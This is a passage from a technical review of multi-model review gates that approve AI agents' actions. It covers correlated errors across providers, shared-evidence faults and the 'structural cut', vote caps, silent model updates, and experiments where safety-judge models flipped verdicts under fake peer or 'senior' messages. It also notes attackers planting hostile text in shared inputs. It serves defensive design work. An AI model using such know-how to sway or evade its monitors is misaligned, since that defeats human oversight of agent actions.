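The pairs with GPT-5.5 did better, but nearly all of the improvement came from how few dangerous actions GPT-5.5 let through on its own. Sending an action to a human does not count as approval in a gate, and by that measure GPT-5.5 let through only about 8 of the 560 dangerous actions. Together with Haiku it let through 6, a joint rate of 1.1%. Haiku caught about 90% of dangerous actions overall, but only two of the eight that GPT-5.5 missed. These counts are small, and nobody had recorded which version of GPT-5.5 gave the verdicts.

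Adding a different kind of checker helped more than adding a judge from a different company. Yang also tested 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The rules and one judge together missed 1.3% of dangerous actions, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. However, Yang's formal tests did not establish independence, and the rules alone missed 53% of dangerous actions in the collection furthest from their intended use. The study is a preprint, and no attacker was trying to get past the gates.

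Yang's judges only read a description of an action, while the agents in *Taxi* (2026) investigated for themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 each searched code to decide whether 2,737 security warnings were real. All four were wrong on 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one repository with doubtful labels. Excluding that repository, all four were wrong on 309 of 1,934 warnings, compared with about 65 expected.

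The excess has several possible sources, because two of the four agents came from Google and the expected counts assume that all warnings are equally hard. Since 89% of the warnings were false alarms, most of the shared errors were probably cases where every agent called harmless code vulnerable, which would be false rejections in a gate.

*Taxi* also shows that different models tend to investigate in the same way. Two models working on the same warning took more similar steps than one model working on two different warnings. In one case, Claude and DeepSeek read the same three files in the same order, but only one called the code vulnerable. So a second provider's agent may reach a different verdict, but it will probably examine the same evidence.

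There is also evidence that models fail differently. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models attempted 50 coding tasks several times each. On seven tasks, at least three of the models settled on a wrong fix, but on many others only one did, so a second model could have objected.

### Shared errors and rare total failures

Models share many errors, but large pools almost never fail completely, because one correct model is enough to prevent it. After the September audit, there was no MATH-500 question that all 67 of Chen's models missed. A gate usually has three or five reviewers, so it has far fewer chances of including a model that answers correctly.

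*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of questions. But the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was wrong on 15.7% of questions, compared with 9.5% for the best single model.

Panels of three fail together more often than these large pools do. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), four panels of three open models answered medical questions without reference documents. On average, all three members of a panel gave the same wrong answer to 5.9% of the questions.

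| Source | Task | Models | Every model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, after the audit | MATH-500 | 67 | 0 of 330 |
| Bradley | MMLU-Pro | 37 | about 1.3% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Colombian law | 15 | 1.6% |
| *Taxi*, without the doubtful repository | Security warnings | 4 | 16% |
| Ding | GPQA | 4 | 6 of 46 (13%) |
| *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* | Medical questions | 3 | 5.9% (same wrong answer) |

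The table shows why an operator shouldn't judge a small panel by the low all-wrong rate of a large pool. It doesn't show how the rate falls as a panel grows, because the tasks differ in difficulty and some of the answer keys are doubtful. Under a majority rule, even the panel's own all-wrong rate understates the risk, as the Colombian figures show.

### What providers have in common

Researchers know more about how much models' errors overlap than about why they do. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so nobody can vary one factor at a time across commercial models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence and lists several links between vendors.

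Models from different providers train on overlapping collections of public text. If a popular tutorial gives a wrong rule for when a replica is safe to delete, several companies' models may have learned that rule. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring, cites earlier work which found that this initial training influenced models' biases more than later tuning did.

Tuning can also make models more alike. Companies commonly use RLHF to adjust a model towards answers that human raters prefer, and *Monocultural Biases* cites a study in which this made outputs much more uniform. If raters at several companies reward confident, agreeable answers, reviewing agents built on those companies' models may all approve outputs too readily.

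Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, can pass on the original's mistakes along with its skills. Companies can also adapt the same base model and sell the results under different names. A buyer may have no way to tell, as with the Google and Writer models. Vendors test against the same benchmarks too, so an error the benchmarks miss can remain in every company's models.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) blames unstated assumptions shared by the models for keeping their failures synchronised in its simulated financial markets. The authors argue that adding providers would not address this main cause, but they leave open whether this holds outside the simulation.

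Models from the same provider can also judge differently. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports a test in which several OpenAI models tried to identify the step where each of 60 agent runs went wrong. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the same step in 47 runs, but Astra and the older o3 agreed in only 8. Some of that gap is noise, because o3 often changed its own answer when asked again. Still, the study concludes that the models formed two lineages with different biases, one tending to blame an early step and the other a late one. Lineage may therefore be a better guide than provider when choosing reviewers.

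When the models' lineage is secret, an engineer can look for signs of it in their writing. For *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much more a compression program could shrink two models' answers together than separately. A large saving means the texts share patterns. They corrected for simple character frequencies by repeating the measurement on scrambled text.

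Pairs with less in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, shared errors fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers showed no such trend. The method could help an operator shortlist reviewers without a test set. However, the association is weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and meaning), and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance predicts. Tieman and Markou have not tested whether panels chosen this way perform better.

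### Outages and silent updates

A provider can affect several votes at once through shared judgment, outages and unannounced model updates. When reviewers share a mistaken belief, they all approve a bad output and the gate releases it. During an outage, their votes don't arrive and the gate blocks good outputs. After an unannounced update, the votes come from a reviewer that the operator has never tested.

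One infrastructure failure can affect several AI companies. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many businesses, disrupted access to both ChatGPT and Claude. A gate calls models through programming interfaces, which may take a different route from the public websites, so an operator has to trace the route of the gate's own requests. A gateway that forwards requests to many companies can also become a shared point of failure. Tieman and Markou reached 29 of their 38 models through one gateway, OpenRouter. A gate built the same way could lose most of its reviewers at once if the gateway failed.

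Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for the tests, but the older Opus 4.8 answered in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the field in each response that names the model. The substitutions fell mostly on one collection of cases, which made comparisons between collections unreliable.

Such a change can greatly affect how many dangerous actions a reviewer approves. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 let through 21 of the 560 dangerous actions and raised 76 false alarms on 379 harmless ones. Sonnet 5 let through 95 and raised only 4 false alarms. If a provider moved a gate from the older model to the newer one without notice, that reviewer's false approvals would more than quadruple, and the operator might notice only the drop in false alarms. Software can guard against this by requesting a dated version and rejecting any vote whose response names a different version.

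### A cap on each provider's votes

An operator can limit the damage from one provider by limiting its votes. Suppose a gate has n reviewers and needs k approvals, and one provider supplies m of the reviewers. If a fault makes all m approve a bad output, they can release it without anyone else's help when m is at least k. To prevent that,

m ≤ k − 1

If the provider goes offline, n − m reviewers remain, and the gate can still release outputs only if they number at least k. That requires

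m ≤ n − k

For a 3-of-5 gate, both caps are two.

| Rule | Cap against false approval, k − 1 | Cap against outage, n − k | Fewest providers that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3-of-3 | 2 | 0 | impossible |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Two providers can never fill all n seats within both caps, because the caps add up to n − 1 and at least one seat is left empty. A unanimous gate can't pass any output during a provider outage, since a single missing vote blocks it.

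Suppose a 3-of-5 gate has two reviewers from provider A, two from B and one from C. If both of A's reviewers approve a bad output, it needs only one more approval to pass. If the other three reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of bad outputs, independently, at least one of them will approve it 27% of the time. Limiting A to two reviewers therefore prevents A from releasing the output alone but leaves a considerable risk. With five providers and one vote each, a bad output approved by A's reviewer would need two more approvals, which would happen about 5% of the time at the same error rate.

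If A goes offline instead, the other three reviewers must all approve. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs, the gate would then block 14% of them, compared with about 0.1% when all five reviewers respond. Letting the software accept a majority of the available reviewers, in this case two of three, would remove the protection against B during the outage, because B's two reviewers could release an output by themselves.

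When one company trains a model and another serves it, the two caps apply to different companies. The cap against false approval should cover models with a common lineage, even if their names differ. This cap is meant for the case He and Yu allow for when they assume, without better evidence, that reviewers from one model family could be perfectly correlated. The cap against outages should cover the company that serves the models and any gateway that requests pass through. Five models from five developers, all running on one cloud service, would meet the cap against false approval but not the cap against outages.

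Ethereum, a public blockchain, has a similar arrangement. Its validators, the computers that vote on new blocks, run programs written by several separate teams. A block becomes final only when validators with two thirds of the staked currency vote for it. A program used by validators with less than a third of the stake can therefore fail without stopping blocks from becoming final, and one with less than two thirds can't make a bad block final alone. In January 2024, a bug in a program called Nethermind stopped its users from processing new blocks. Only about 8% of validators ran Nethermind, so the network kept working. The same bug in a program with more than a third of the stake could have stopped blocks from becoming final.

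Caps on votes don't protect against errors that all providers share. Five models from five companies, each on its own servers, would satisfy both caps but could still all approve deleting the busy replica if they had all read the monitoring service's false report.

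## What happens when all the agents read the same inputs?

If several reviewers rely on one input, an error in it can mislead all of them, however different their models are. In the replica example, three models from three companies could all approve the deletion because each had read the monitoring service's false report that no queries were active, so their three approvals would rest on only one piece of evidence about the queries.

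*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu) analyses this problem using the structural cut, which is the number of separate upstream faults needed for errors to reach enough reviewers to pass an output. An engineer can calculate the cut from a map of what each reviewer reads, before the panel has judged anything, whereas measuring error correlation requires a large set of judged cases.

### How several votes come to rest on one source

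A shared input is easy to notice when all the reviewers read one dashboard, but harder when they read different copies of the same data. Two reviewers might query separate caches of monitoring data that both draw on one database, so an error in the database would appear in both caches.

He and Yu's benchmark tasks include shared documents and tools as well as shared readings. In some tasks, a stored copy of a company's data policy omits a limit on where data may go, so every reviewer that retrieves the copy applies the wrong policy. In others, a security scanner fails to report a firewall rule that lets in traffic from anywhere, so reviewers will all miss the problem even if each runs the scanner itself. Other tasks involve access requests whose summary cites an emergency that never happened, which a reviewer could discover only by looking in the incident system.

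Reviewers share some inputs by design. A gate usually gives them all the same instructions, and if those instructions treat a zero reading as proof that a database is idle, every reviewer makes the same mistake. The reviewers also all read the same proposal. Suppose a planning agent concluded last week that nobody uses the replica, and the proposal repeats this as an established fact. Even if three reviewers have separate data sources, they all read that claim. They should check it rather than assume it's true, but its wording can make them less likely to do so. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, false claims spread much further when they looked like company policy.

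Shared inputs are also useful to attackers, because hostile text in a document that every reviewer reads can sway several votes at once.

### Finding the structural cut

To find the structural cut, an engineer lists the faults to consider, traces which reviewers each one reaches, and looks for the smallest set of faults that reaches at least k reviewers. In symbols, if R(F) is the set of reviewers that a set of faults F reaches, then

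structural cut = the smallest |F| for which |R(F)| ≥ k

Take a 3-of-5 gate with three data sources.

| Fault | Reviewers it reaches |
|---|---|
| Source A is wrong | 1 and 2 |
| Source B is wrong | 3 and 4 |
| Source C is wrong | 5 |

The gate needs three approvals, and no single fault on the list reaches three reviewers. Faults in A and B together reach four, so the cut, which is the smallest number of faults that can produce three approvals, is two. Now suppose the engineer discovers that A and B are two services reading the same database. The engineer adds a new fault to the list, "the database is wrong", which reaches reviewers 1 to 4. That fault alone can produce the three approvals, so the cut is one. The gate was just as fragile before anyone noticed the shared database.

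He and Yu prove that adding a fault to the list, or finding that a known fault reaches more reviewers, can lower the cut but never raise it. An incomplete list therefore makes a panel look at least as safe as it really is.

Each reviewer also has a fault of its own, such as misreading a correct report, that affects no other reviewer. Any k of these private faults together can pass an output, so the cut is never more than k. If no fault affects more than r reviewers, the cut is also at least k / r, rounded up. In the example with separate sources, r is 2 and k is 3, so the cut must be two or three.

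The voting rule matters as much as the sources:

| Rule | Cut with A, B and C separate | Cut if A and B share a database |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 1 |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 1 |
| 5-of-5 | 3 | 2 |

Raising the threshold from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 gains nothing here, because A and B together already reach four reviewers. For a panel this small, a program can try every combination of faults. The exact calculation is NP-hard (He and Yu), which means no known method stays fast in every case as panels and fault lists grow.

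### Why more reviewers don't help at the same threshold

If the cut is one, adding reviewers with new sources may not raise it. Suppose two more reviewers join the panel, each with its own source, and the gate still needs three approvals. The cut remains one because the database reaches reviewers 1 to 4, and any three of them can pass an output without the new reviewers.

The same argument works for any panel. Any set of faults that could get an output passed before the panel grew can still do so afterwards, because the faults reach the same k reviewers and k approvals are still enough. Adding a reviewer can even lower the cut. In the original 3-of-5 gate with separate sources, if a sixth reviewer also read source A, A would then reach three reviewers and the cut would fall from two to one. He and Yu also prove that a panel of any size can have a cut of one, because one source could feed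 every reviewer.

To raise the cut, the operator has to change the threshold or the sources. With seven reviewers and a 5-of-7 rule, a database fault would meet the threshold only if combined with another fault, so the cut would be two. Alternatively, the operator could keep the 3-of-5 rule and move two of the four affected reviewers to new, separate sources. The database would then reach only two reviewers, and the cut would again be two. Moving only one would leave three reviewers on the database, which is enough to meet the threshold.

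### What the cut guarantees

He and Yu's main theorem is that if the cut is c, an unsafe output can pass only when at least c of the listed faults occur together. If an unsafe deletion passes, at least k reviewers approved it in error. If every error comes from a listed fault, the faults that occurred must together reach those reviewers. By the definition of the cut, that takes at least c faults.

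The argument depends on three assumptions. Approving an unsafe change must count as an error, even if the evidence made approval reasonable. Every such error must trace back to at least one listed fault that occurred. The map must include every reviewer that each fault reaches, though including extra reviewers is safe.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet. In the earlier example of the monthly accounts, the safety rule left out something that mattered, so reviewers who applied it correctly still approved a harmful deletion. Even with five truthful sources and a calculated cut of three or more, that one unlisted omission would let the deletion through. The engineer could add "the rule is incomplete" to the list of faults, but it affects every reviewer, so any panel judging by that rule would then have a cut of one. He and Yu therefore present every cut as relative to a stated list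 of faults.

The cut is a count of faults, so it also doesn't reflect how likely they are. Suppose a false reading always fools the reviewers that receive it, and the reviewers make no other mistakes. In the 3-of-5 gate with separate sources, any two false sources can pass an unsafe output. If each source is independently wrong on 2% of unsafe proposals, at least two are wrong on 0.12% of them. If A and B instead share a database that is wrong on 2% of unsafe proposals, the gate passes that 2%. But if the three separate sources were each wrong on 15%, the gate would pass about 6%, so a gate with a cut of two and poor sources can pass more unsafe outputs than a gate with a cut of one and a good source.

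### A simulation of shared and separate evidence

In a simulation, He and Yu compared four panels of three reviewers. The panels used either one model or three, and either one shared source or three separate ones. In each faulted run, one source went wrong. The table shows how often the gate then approved an unsafe proposal.

| Models | Evidence | False approvals, 2-of-3 | False approvals, 3-of-3 |
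|---|---|---|---|
| One | Shared | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Three | Shared | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| One | Separate | 6.7% | 0.11% |
| Three | Separate | 6.7% | 0.06% |

Giving the reviewers separate evidence reduced false approvals under the 2-of-3 rule by a factor of about 14, while changing the models made almost no difference. With separate evidence, the fault reached only one reviewer, so the gate passed the output only if a second reviewer made an unrelated error.

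He and Yu simulated the reviewers with programmed probabilities instead of language models, so the results follow from numbers they chose. In a run on false telemetry, for example, each affected reviewer had a 94% chance of approving an unsafe proposal. The formula for a k-of-n rule predicts that two or more of three will approve 98.96% of the time, and the simulation gave 99.6%. Comparing the two figures is a useful check on the software, but it can't show how often a real model would treat a false metric as true.

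The four-way comparison also left out faults in the models themselves. On the panel with one model and separate evidence, such a fault would reach every reviewer and lower the panel's cut from two to one. He and Yu simulated a similar fault elsewhere, in the reviewers' shared computation or prompt. When it reached all three reviewers, 82.2% of unsafe proposals passed under a 2-of-3 rule. The two 6.7% figures are therefore identical because of the set-up, and they are no reason to stop mixing models.

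The figures for unanimity with shared evidence may be too low. In the simulation, each reviewer had an independent chance of rejecting the false reading, so requiring a third approval helped a little. Real models that receive the same false number and apply the same rule may not be independent in this way. If one approves because the report shows zero queries, the others probably will too.

In other runs of the simulation, the false approval rate depended on how many reviewers the fault affected. When one fault reached every reviewer, the rate was 96.2% for a single reviewer, 99.6% for three under a majority rule and 100% for five or seven. Adding reviewers raised the rate because each was more likely to be wrong than right once the fault had occurred, which is Condorcet's theorem in reverse. When the fault reached only two of five reviewers under a 3-of-5 rule, the rate fell to 11.6%, and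 when it reached one, the rate was 0.2%. Passing the false information through intermediate conclusions weakened its effect only gradually. The gate passed 95.6% of unsafe proposals after one intermediate step and 76.7% after three.

Reviewers also disagreed more often when they had separate sources, in about 91% of cases compared with 26% when one model reviewed shared evidence. A split vote could therefore warn an operator that a source has failed, even when the majority decides correctly.

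The 120-task benchmark is meant to test all this on real models. It has 80 unsafe proposals and 40 safe ones. Each comes with three packages of evidence, and one package is false on the unsafe tasks. The protocol calls for the same four panels and five repetitions of each task. He and Yu specified the test but did not run it in that paper, and their two later papers discussed below don't report a run either. Real models might do better than the simulated reviewers, for example by doubting a sudden zero on a busy system, but they might also misread the truthful packages.

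### Records of where evidence came from

A gate can check the cut only if it knows what each reviewer read. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a suitable record, called a receipt. It records a claim, such as "no active queries", along with the claim's source, the time of the observation, the system and version it applies to, and the other sources it depends on. A digital signature shows who issued the receipt and that nobody has altered it.

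*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu) proposes a controller that calculates the cut twice. The first calculation uses the sources the reviewers plan to read, and the controller uses the result to choose a panel. After the votes, it recalculates the cut from the sources they actually read, which can differ. For example, a reviewer might use the monitoring service because the network record was unavailable. If the new cut is below the operator's minimum, the deletion stays blocked even if every reviewer approved it. The controller must then change the panel, the evidence or the voting rule and collect new votes.

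In *Cognitive Admission Control*, He and Yu tested such a check on a simulated database whose standby copy was about to take over. Three sources approved the takeover, but all three approvals stemmed from the same fault. The policy required all three approvals and a cut of at least two. The software blocked the takeover in all 30 trials with the cut check on, and all 30 ended in harm with it off. A comparison system that reread the database's state just before acting, but didn't check the cut, also caused harm in all 30. When the sources were separate and the database was healthy, the full system completed all 30 takeovers.

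The test used 30 variations of one invented case, with synthetic receipts and no language models. The researchers also supplied the map of dependencies, so the test shows that the software enforces a map it is given. Finding the dependencies in a real company is a separate and probably harder job.

Missing records can make the calculated cut too high. In the 3-of-5 gate where A and B read the same database, if B's receipt lists its cache but not the database behind it, the gate will calculate a cut of two when the true cut is one. An operator that requires a cut of two will then release outputs that one bad database can control. A false record has the same effect, whether an attacker forged it or a developer copied the wrong source name into a template. Signatures help against forgery, but a signed receipt can still contain a wrong reading or an incomplete list of dependencies.

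He and Yu's remedy is to treat unknown dependencies as shared. If the gate can't tell where two reviewers' evidence came from, it assumes one fault could reach both. This keeps gaps in the records from raising the cut, provided the gate can recognise them as gaps. However, poor record-keeping then causes the gate to block more proposals, including good ones.

### Counting evidence instead of votes

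*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) removes the vote from the decision. Language models can still propose an action and argue for it, but a fixed program decides whether enough separate evidence supports it, regardless of how many models agree.

The program accepts an argument only if it is a formal proof that starts from signed readings and applies rules the operator wrote in advance. The operator also supplies a map that assigns each source to a failure domain, a group of equipment that can fail together. After checking each step, the program looks for the largest set of complete proofs in which no two share a reading, a collector or a failure domain. The action requires at least k proofs in that set.

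If the operator's rules are sound, a proof with a false conclusion must contain at least one false reading. If k proofs share no failure domain and their conclusion is wrong, at least k domains must have produced false readings. Requiring three such proofs therefore protects against false readings from any two domains. The readings must also describe the same moment, or the program could combine facts that were never true at the same time.

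Two proofs that share a reading don't count as independent, even if they overlap only partly. Suppose three readings come from three domains, and one proof uses readings 1 and 2, another uses 2 and 3, and the last uses 1 and 3. Any two of them share a reading, so the program counts all three as one. This is stricter than the logic requires, because it would take two false readings to spoil all three proofs. The stricter rule is safer, but it blocks some justified actions.

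In He and Yu's worked example, a database's primary, the copy that accepts changes, stops answering ordinary queries. The operator requires three separate proofs before promoting a standby to replace it. Five agents each propose the promotion and cite the same failed query. Because they all rely on one reading, the program counts one proof and blocks the promotion. It then requests two more readings, one from the machine's separate management connection and one from the service that records which copy is the primary. Both confirm that the primary is down, which brings the total to the required three proofs.

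That still doesn't show whether promoting the standby is safe. The primary might have crashed, or it might be running normally behind a broken network link. If it is still running, promoting the standby would leave two databases accepting conflicting changes. The program starts with a list of possible situations and rules one out only when readings from k separate failure domains contradict it. It permits an action only if the action would be safe in every remaining situation. In the example, the two extra readings bring the number of domains contradicting a broken link to k, so the program permits the promotion.

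In a test with scripted agents, He and Yu switched off the count of separate proofs. The system then took all five actions whose stated reason was false, compared with one of the five when the count was on. None of the five broke a safety condition, because the list of possible situations protects against that separately, but an unnecessary failover still disrupts users.

The researchers, He and Yu, also wrote and labelled 36 cases themselves and ran live language models on each case five times in each of three arrangements. The design's assumptions held in 31 of the cases, and none of the 465 runs on those cases led to an unsafe action. Because the runs repeat the same 31 cases, they are much weaker evidence than 465 different cases would be. Even if the 31 cases were a random sample of real incidents, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

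One Claude Sonnet agent with access to all the readings resolved 43 of 45 incidents in which action was appropriate, and panels of five agents resolved all 45. Both misses were on the same incident. The extra agents helped slightly with finding proofs, but the single agent was just as safe and answered about four to six times faster.

The other five cases were designed to break an assumption. In one, the map assigned a source to the wrong failure domain, and the program allowed an unsafe action in the scripted test. Of the 75 live runs of these five cases, 47 ended in an unsafe action. The design avoids trusting the models' judgment, but people must still write correct rules, list the possible situations and know which equipment fails together.

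### When separate evidence doesn't exist

All these designs work best when several sources can each answer the whole question, which often isn't the case. He and Yu's benchmark avoids this problem because every truthful package is built to contain enough information to decide. For the replica, reviewers must check both active queries and lag. A real record of network traffic would show that programs were connected but would normally contain little information about lag, so a reviewer with only that record couldn't apply the whole rule.

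If such a reviewer rejects everything it can't verify, a strict gate will block most good proposals. If the operator instead gives every reviewer the same lag reading, a false reading reaches all of them. The engineer can then calculate a cut for each condition. With three separate sources for queries and one for lag, a 3-of-3 gate has a cut of three against errors about queries and one against errors about lag. The operator can decide whether the harm from a false lag reading justifies adding a second measurement.

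Separate evidence may also be weaker. Suppose three reviewers each have their own poor source, and each wrongly approves 20% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 15% of good ones. Their errors are independent. The earlier panel had better evidence, but a common cause led all of its reviewers to wrongly approve 2% of bad outputs.

| | Separate, weaker evidence | Shared, better evidence |
|---|---|---|
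| Bad outputs passed, 3-of-3 | 0.8% | 2.05% |
| Good outputs blocked, 3-of-3 | 39% | 14% |
| Bad outputs passed, 2-of-3 | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| Good outputs blocked, 2-of-3 | 6% | 0.7% |

When all three agents must agree, giving each its own source lowers false approvals but blocks far more good outputs. When only two of the three must agree, separate sources increase false approvals and also block more good outputs. An operator shouldn't replace a good shared source with three bad ones just to reduce false approvals.

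Sometimes the system can obtain the missing evidence. In *Cognitive Admission Control*, the software requests the specific readings it lacks, and it completed all 30 trials in which those readings were available on request. It refused to act in another 30 trials, in which the action would have been safe but a source stayed unavailable. Extra read-only checks also helped in the live tests of *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, where five agents resolved all nine incidents in which action was appropriate, up from four without the checks.

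An early version of that system shows that a strict evidence requirement can also block necessary actions. He and Yu report that, in a trial with five models, it blocked every unsafe action but also failed to act in all 19 incidents that called for action. It ran none of the 549 checks that the agents requested. Part of the cause was a design mistake that made the software discard 95 valid proofs from agents that had voted to wait or investigate.

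The company could also get new evidence about the replica by temporarily blocking new connections to it for a day and watching for errors in the programs that use the database. Errors would show that the replica was in use even if the monitoring service still reported zero queries. A day without errors would be weaker evidence that it was unused, since a program that connects once a month might not have tried that day.

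Some facts have only one authoritative source. For example, the approval system and every report copied from it rely on the same entry to show whether a manager approved a change. If someone entered the approval by mistake, three reviewers reading three copies can't detect it, but asking the manager could reveal the error.

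## Does independence survive when agents see each other's answers?

Reviewers with different models and separate evidence can still lose their independence if they read one another's verdicts before voting. Suppose the three reviewers of the replica deletion post their views in a shared channel. The first has checked the monitoring service and writes that the replica is idle. The second has seen live traffic, but after reading the first reviewer's message, it decides the traffic must be a routine health check and approves. The third sees two approvals and adds its own. The gate counts three approvals, although only the first reviewer based its verdict on its own evidence. The second would have objected if it had voted before opening the channel.

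### What averaging does to a unanimous vote

Suppose five reviewers judge independently and each wrongly approves 30% of bad outputs. All five are wrong together on 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of them. In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu calculate what happens if the five average their opinions before voting. Each approval counts as 1 and each rejection as 0, and every reviewer then adopts whichever verdict is closer to the average. If three or more reviewers start out wrong, all five end up wrong. The chance of that is

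10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 16.3%

The reviewers are now unanimous every time, but their unanimity only repeats the first majority. The operator's choice of k no longer has any effect:

| Rule | Bad outputs passed, separate votes | Bad outputs passed, after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 83.2% | 16.3% |
| 2-of-5 | 47.2% | 16.3% |
| 3-of-5 | 16.3% | 16.3% |
| 4-of-5 | 3.1% | 16.3% |
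| 5-of-5 | 0.24% | 16.3% |

If an operator sets a 5-of-5 rule but lets the reviewers confer before voting, the rule is effectively 3-of-5. Counting separate votes under a 3-of-5 rule would give the same result and also show whether the panel had split three to two.

He and Yu point out that averaging doesn't reduce the panel to a single reviewer, because 16.3% is still well below 30%. They expect real debate to do worse, since language models start with related errors and don't influence one another equally.

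He and Yu also model reviewers who move only part of the way. Each reviewer has a numerical score and, in every round, moves it a fraction γ of the distance towards the group's average. If nobody adds new reasoning, the differences between scores are multiplied by 1 − γ each round. With γ at one half, five independent scores count as five effective votes at the start, two after one round and 1.25 after two. These figures again describe an average score, not the gate's false approval rate. He and Yu call the model stylised, and it doesn't estimate how far real agents move.

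Reviewers can lose their independence without any discussion if they vote in turn and see the earlier votes. Suppose three reviewers would each wrongly approve 10% of bad outputs on their own, but the third approves whenever the first two have. A 3-of-3 gate then passes 1% of bad outputs, instead of the 0.1% it would pass if all three voted independently.

### A safety panel under social pressure

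*Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) measured how much a shared message changes a panel's judgments. Six open-weight models from five families labelled items from six datasets as safe or unsafe. The items included user requests, dialogues and descriptions of everyday actions. Each model judged an item alone, then again after reading a message in which six peers gave the wrong label. In the control condition, the six peers each declined to comment. Hu and Qu wrote the peers' lines, so the models never saw one another's real votes.

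The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe. In a gate's terms, an item needed at least three approvals to pass, and flagging a harmless item was a false rejection.

| Harmless items flagged | Average reviewer | Panel | Panel, predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
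| Peers giving the wrong label | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

The panel did better than its average member when peers were silent, but worse after reading the wrong-label message, when it flagged every harmless item in all six datasets. One was a question about how to gut a fish, which all six models called safe when judging alone and unsafe after reading the message.

The last column shows that independent errors would also have produced a rate of about 100%, given how often each model erred after the message. An engineer who tested the panel only with the message in place might therefore find little correlation between errors and still have a gate that blocks everything. Comparing each reviewer's error rate with and without the message reveals the problem, and Hu and Qu recommend doing this before deployment.

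When a message contradicted a model's verdict, the model switched to "unsafe" about 75% of the time but to "safe" only about 17% of the time. The panel's rate of false approvals (missed harmful items) rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

This suggests that in a gate that approves actions, reviewers who read each other's objections will mostly block good proposals. One mistaken objection could keep an idle replica running for months. An operator whose gate rejects nearly everything will probably loosen the rule or switch the gate off.

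The panel's false approvals rose only slightly, but the average reviewer's rate of missed harmful items rose from 8.2% to 22.1%. Much of that increase probably came from Qwen2.5-7B, the only model that usually followed its peers when they answered "safe", and the rest of the panel outvoted it. A gate with several such models would not have that protection.

A claim of seniority also led to wrong approvals more often than peer opinion did. When a single "senior" authority called a harmful item safe, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 99.4% of its correct verdicts and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 75.8%. Two other models did so about a third of the time, and the remaining two never did. In a 2-of-3 gate that included Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, such a claim would let through at least about three quarters of the harmful items that both had caught alone, whatever the third reviewer decided.

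These were small models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and they judged content rather than actions on live systems. A smaller test of four OpenAI models gave mixed results. GPT-3.5-turbo flagged every harmless item it had first called safe, while GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on only 8% to 20% of such items. The newer GPT-5.4-mini changed between 12% and 58%, depending on the dataset, so newer models aren't always more resistant. Telling a reviewer to think for itself reversed only 44% of the shifted verdicts of Qwen2.5-7B, the only model with enough cases to test, so that instruction isn't a reliable fix either.

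### Does debate make answers better?

Discussion can improve answers. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three agents with different expert personas but the same underlying Llama 3 model discussed questions and settled on an answer, either by voting or by reaching a required level of agreement. On MMLU-Pro, groups using the smaller Llama 3 model scored 36.0% on average when they had to reach consensus, compared with 32.2% for one agent reasoning step by step. Averaged over three knowledge tests, consensus beat voting by 2.8 percentage points. The researchers suggest that repeated checks by several agents catch small factual errors, which is also what a consensus gate is meant to do.

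Voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on three reasoning tests, mostly because of a set of murder mysteries on which voting scored 54.8% and consensus 28.4%. The voting agents had also discussed the question first, so neither result shows whether agents should talk at all.

Other results from the same study support having agents think separately. On StrategyQA, a test of multi-step reasoning, accuracy rose by an average of 3.3% when each agent wrote its own answer before reading the others'. It rose by 7.4% when the agents also stopped talking and saw only one another's solutions from the previous round. Longer discussions before the vote slightly reduced accuracy.

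When Kaesberg and colleagues asked agents to challenge a group's final answer, those that had read the discussion did so less often than those that had not, with a 60% decrease on StrategyQA. When agents could approve as many candidate answers as they liked, they often approved all of them, so 59% of those votes ended without a decision. Reviewers at a gate only approve or reject, so an operator should check that they don't approve answers this readily.

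In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of letting them debate. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, and the researchers compared a majority vote on the first answers with the results of several forms of debate.

| Average accuracy | One agent | Best form of debate | Majority vote, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|
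| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 70% | 72% |

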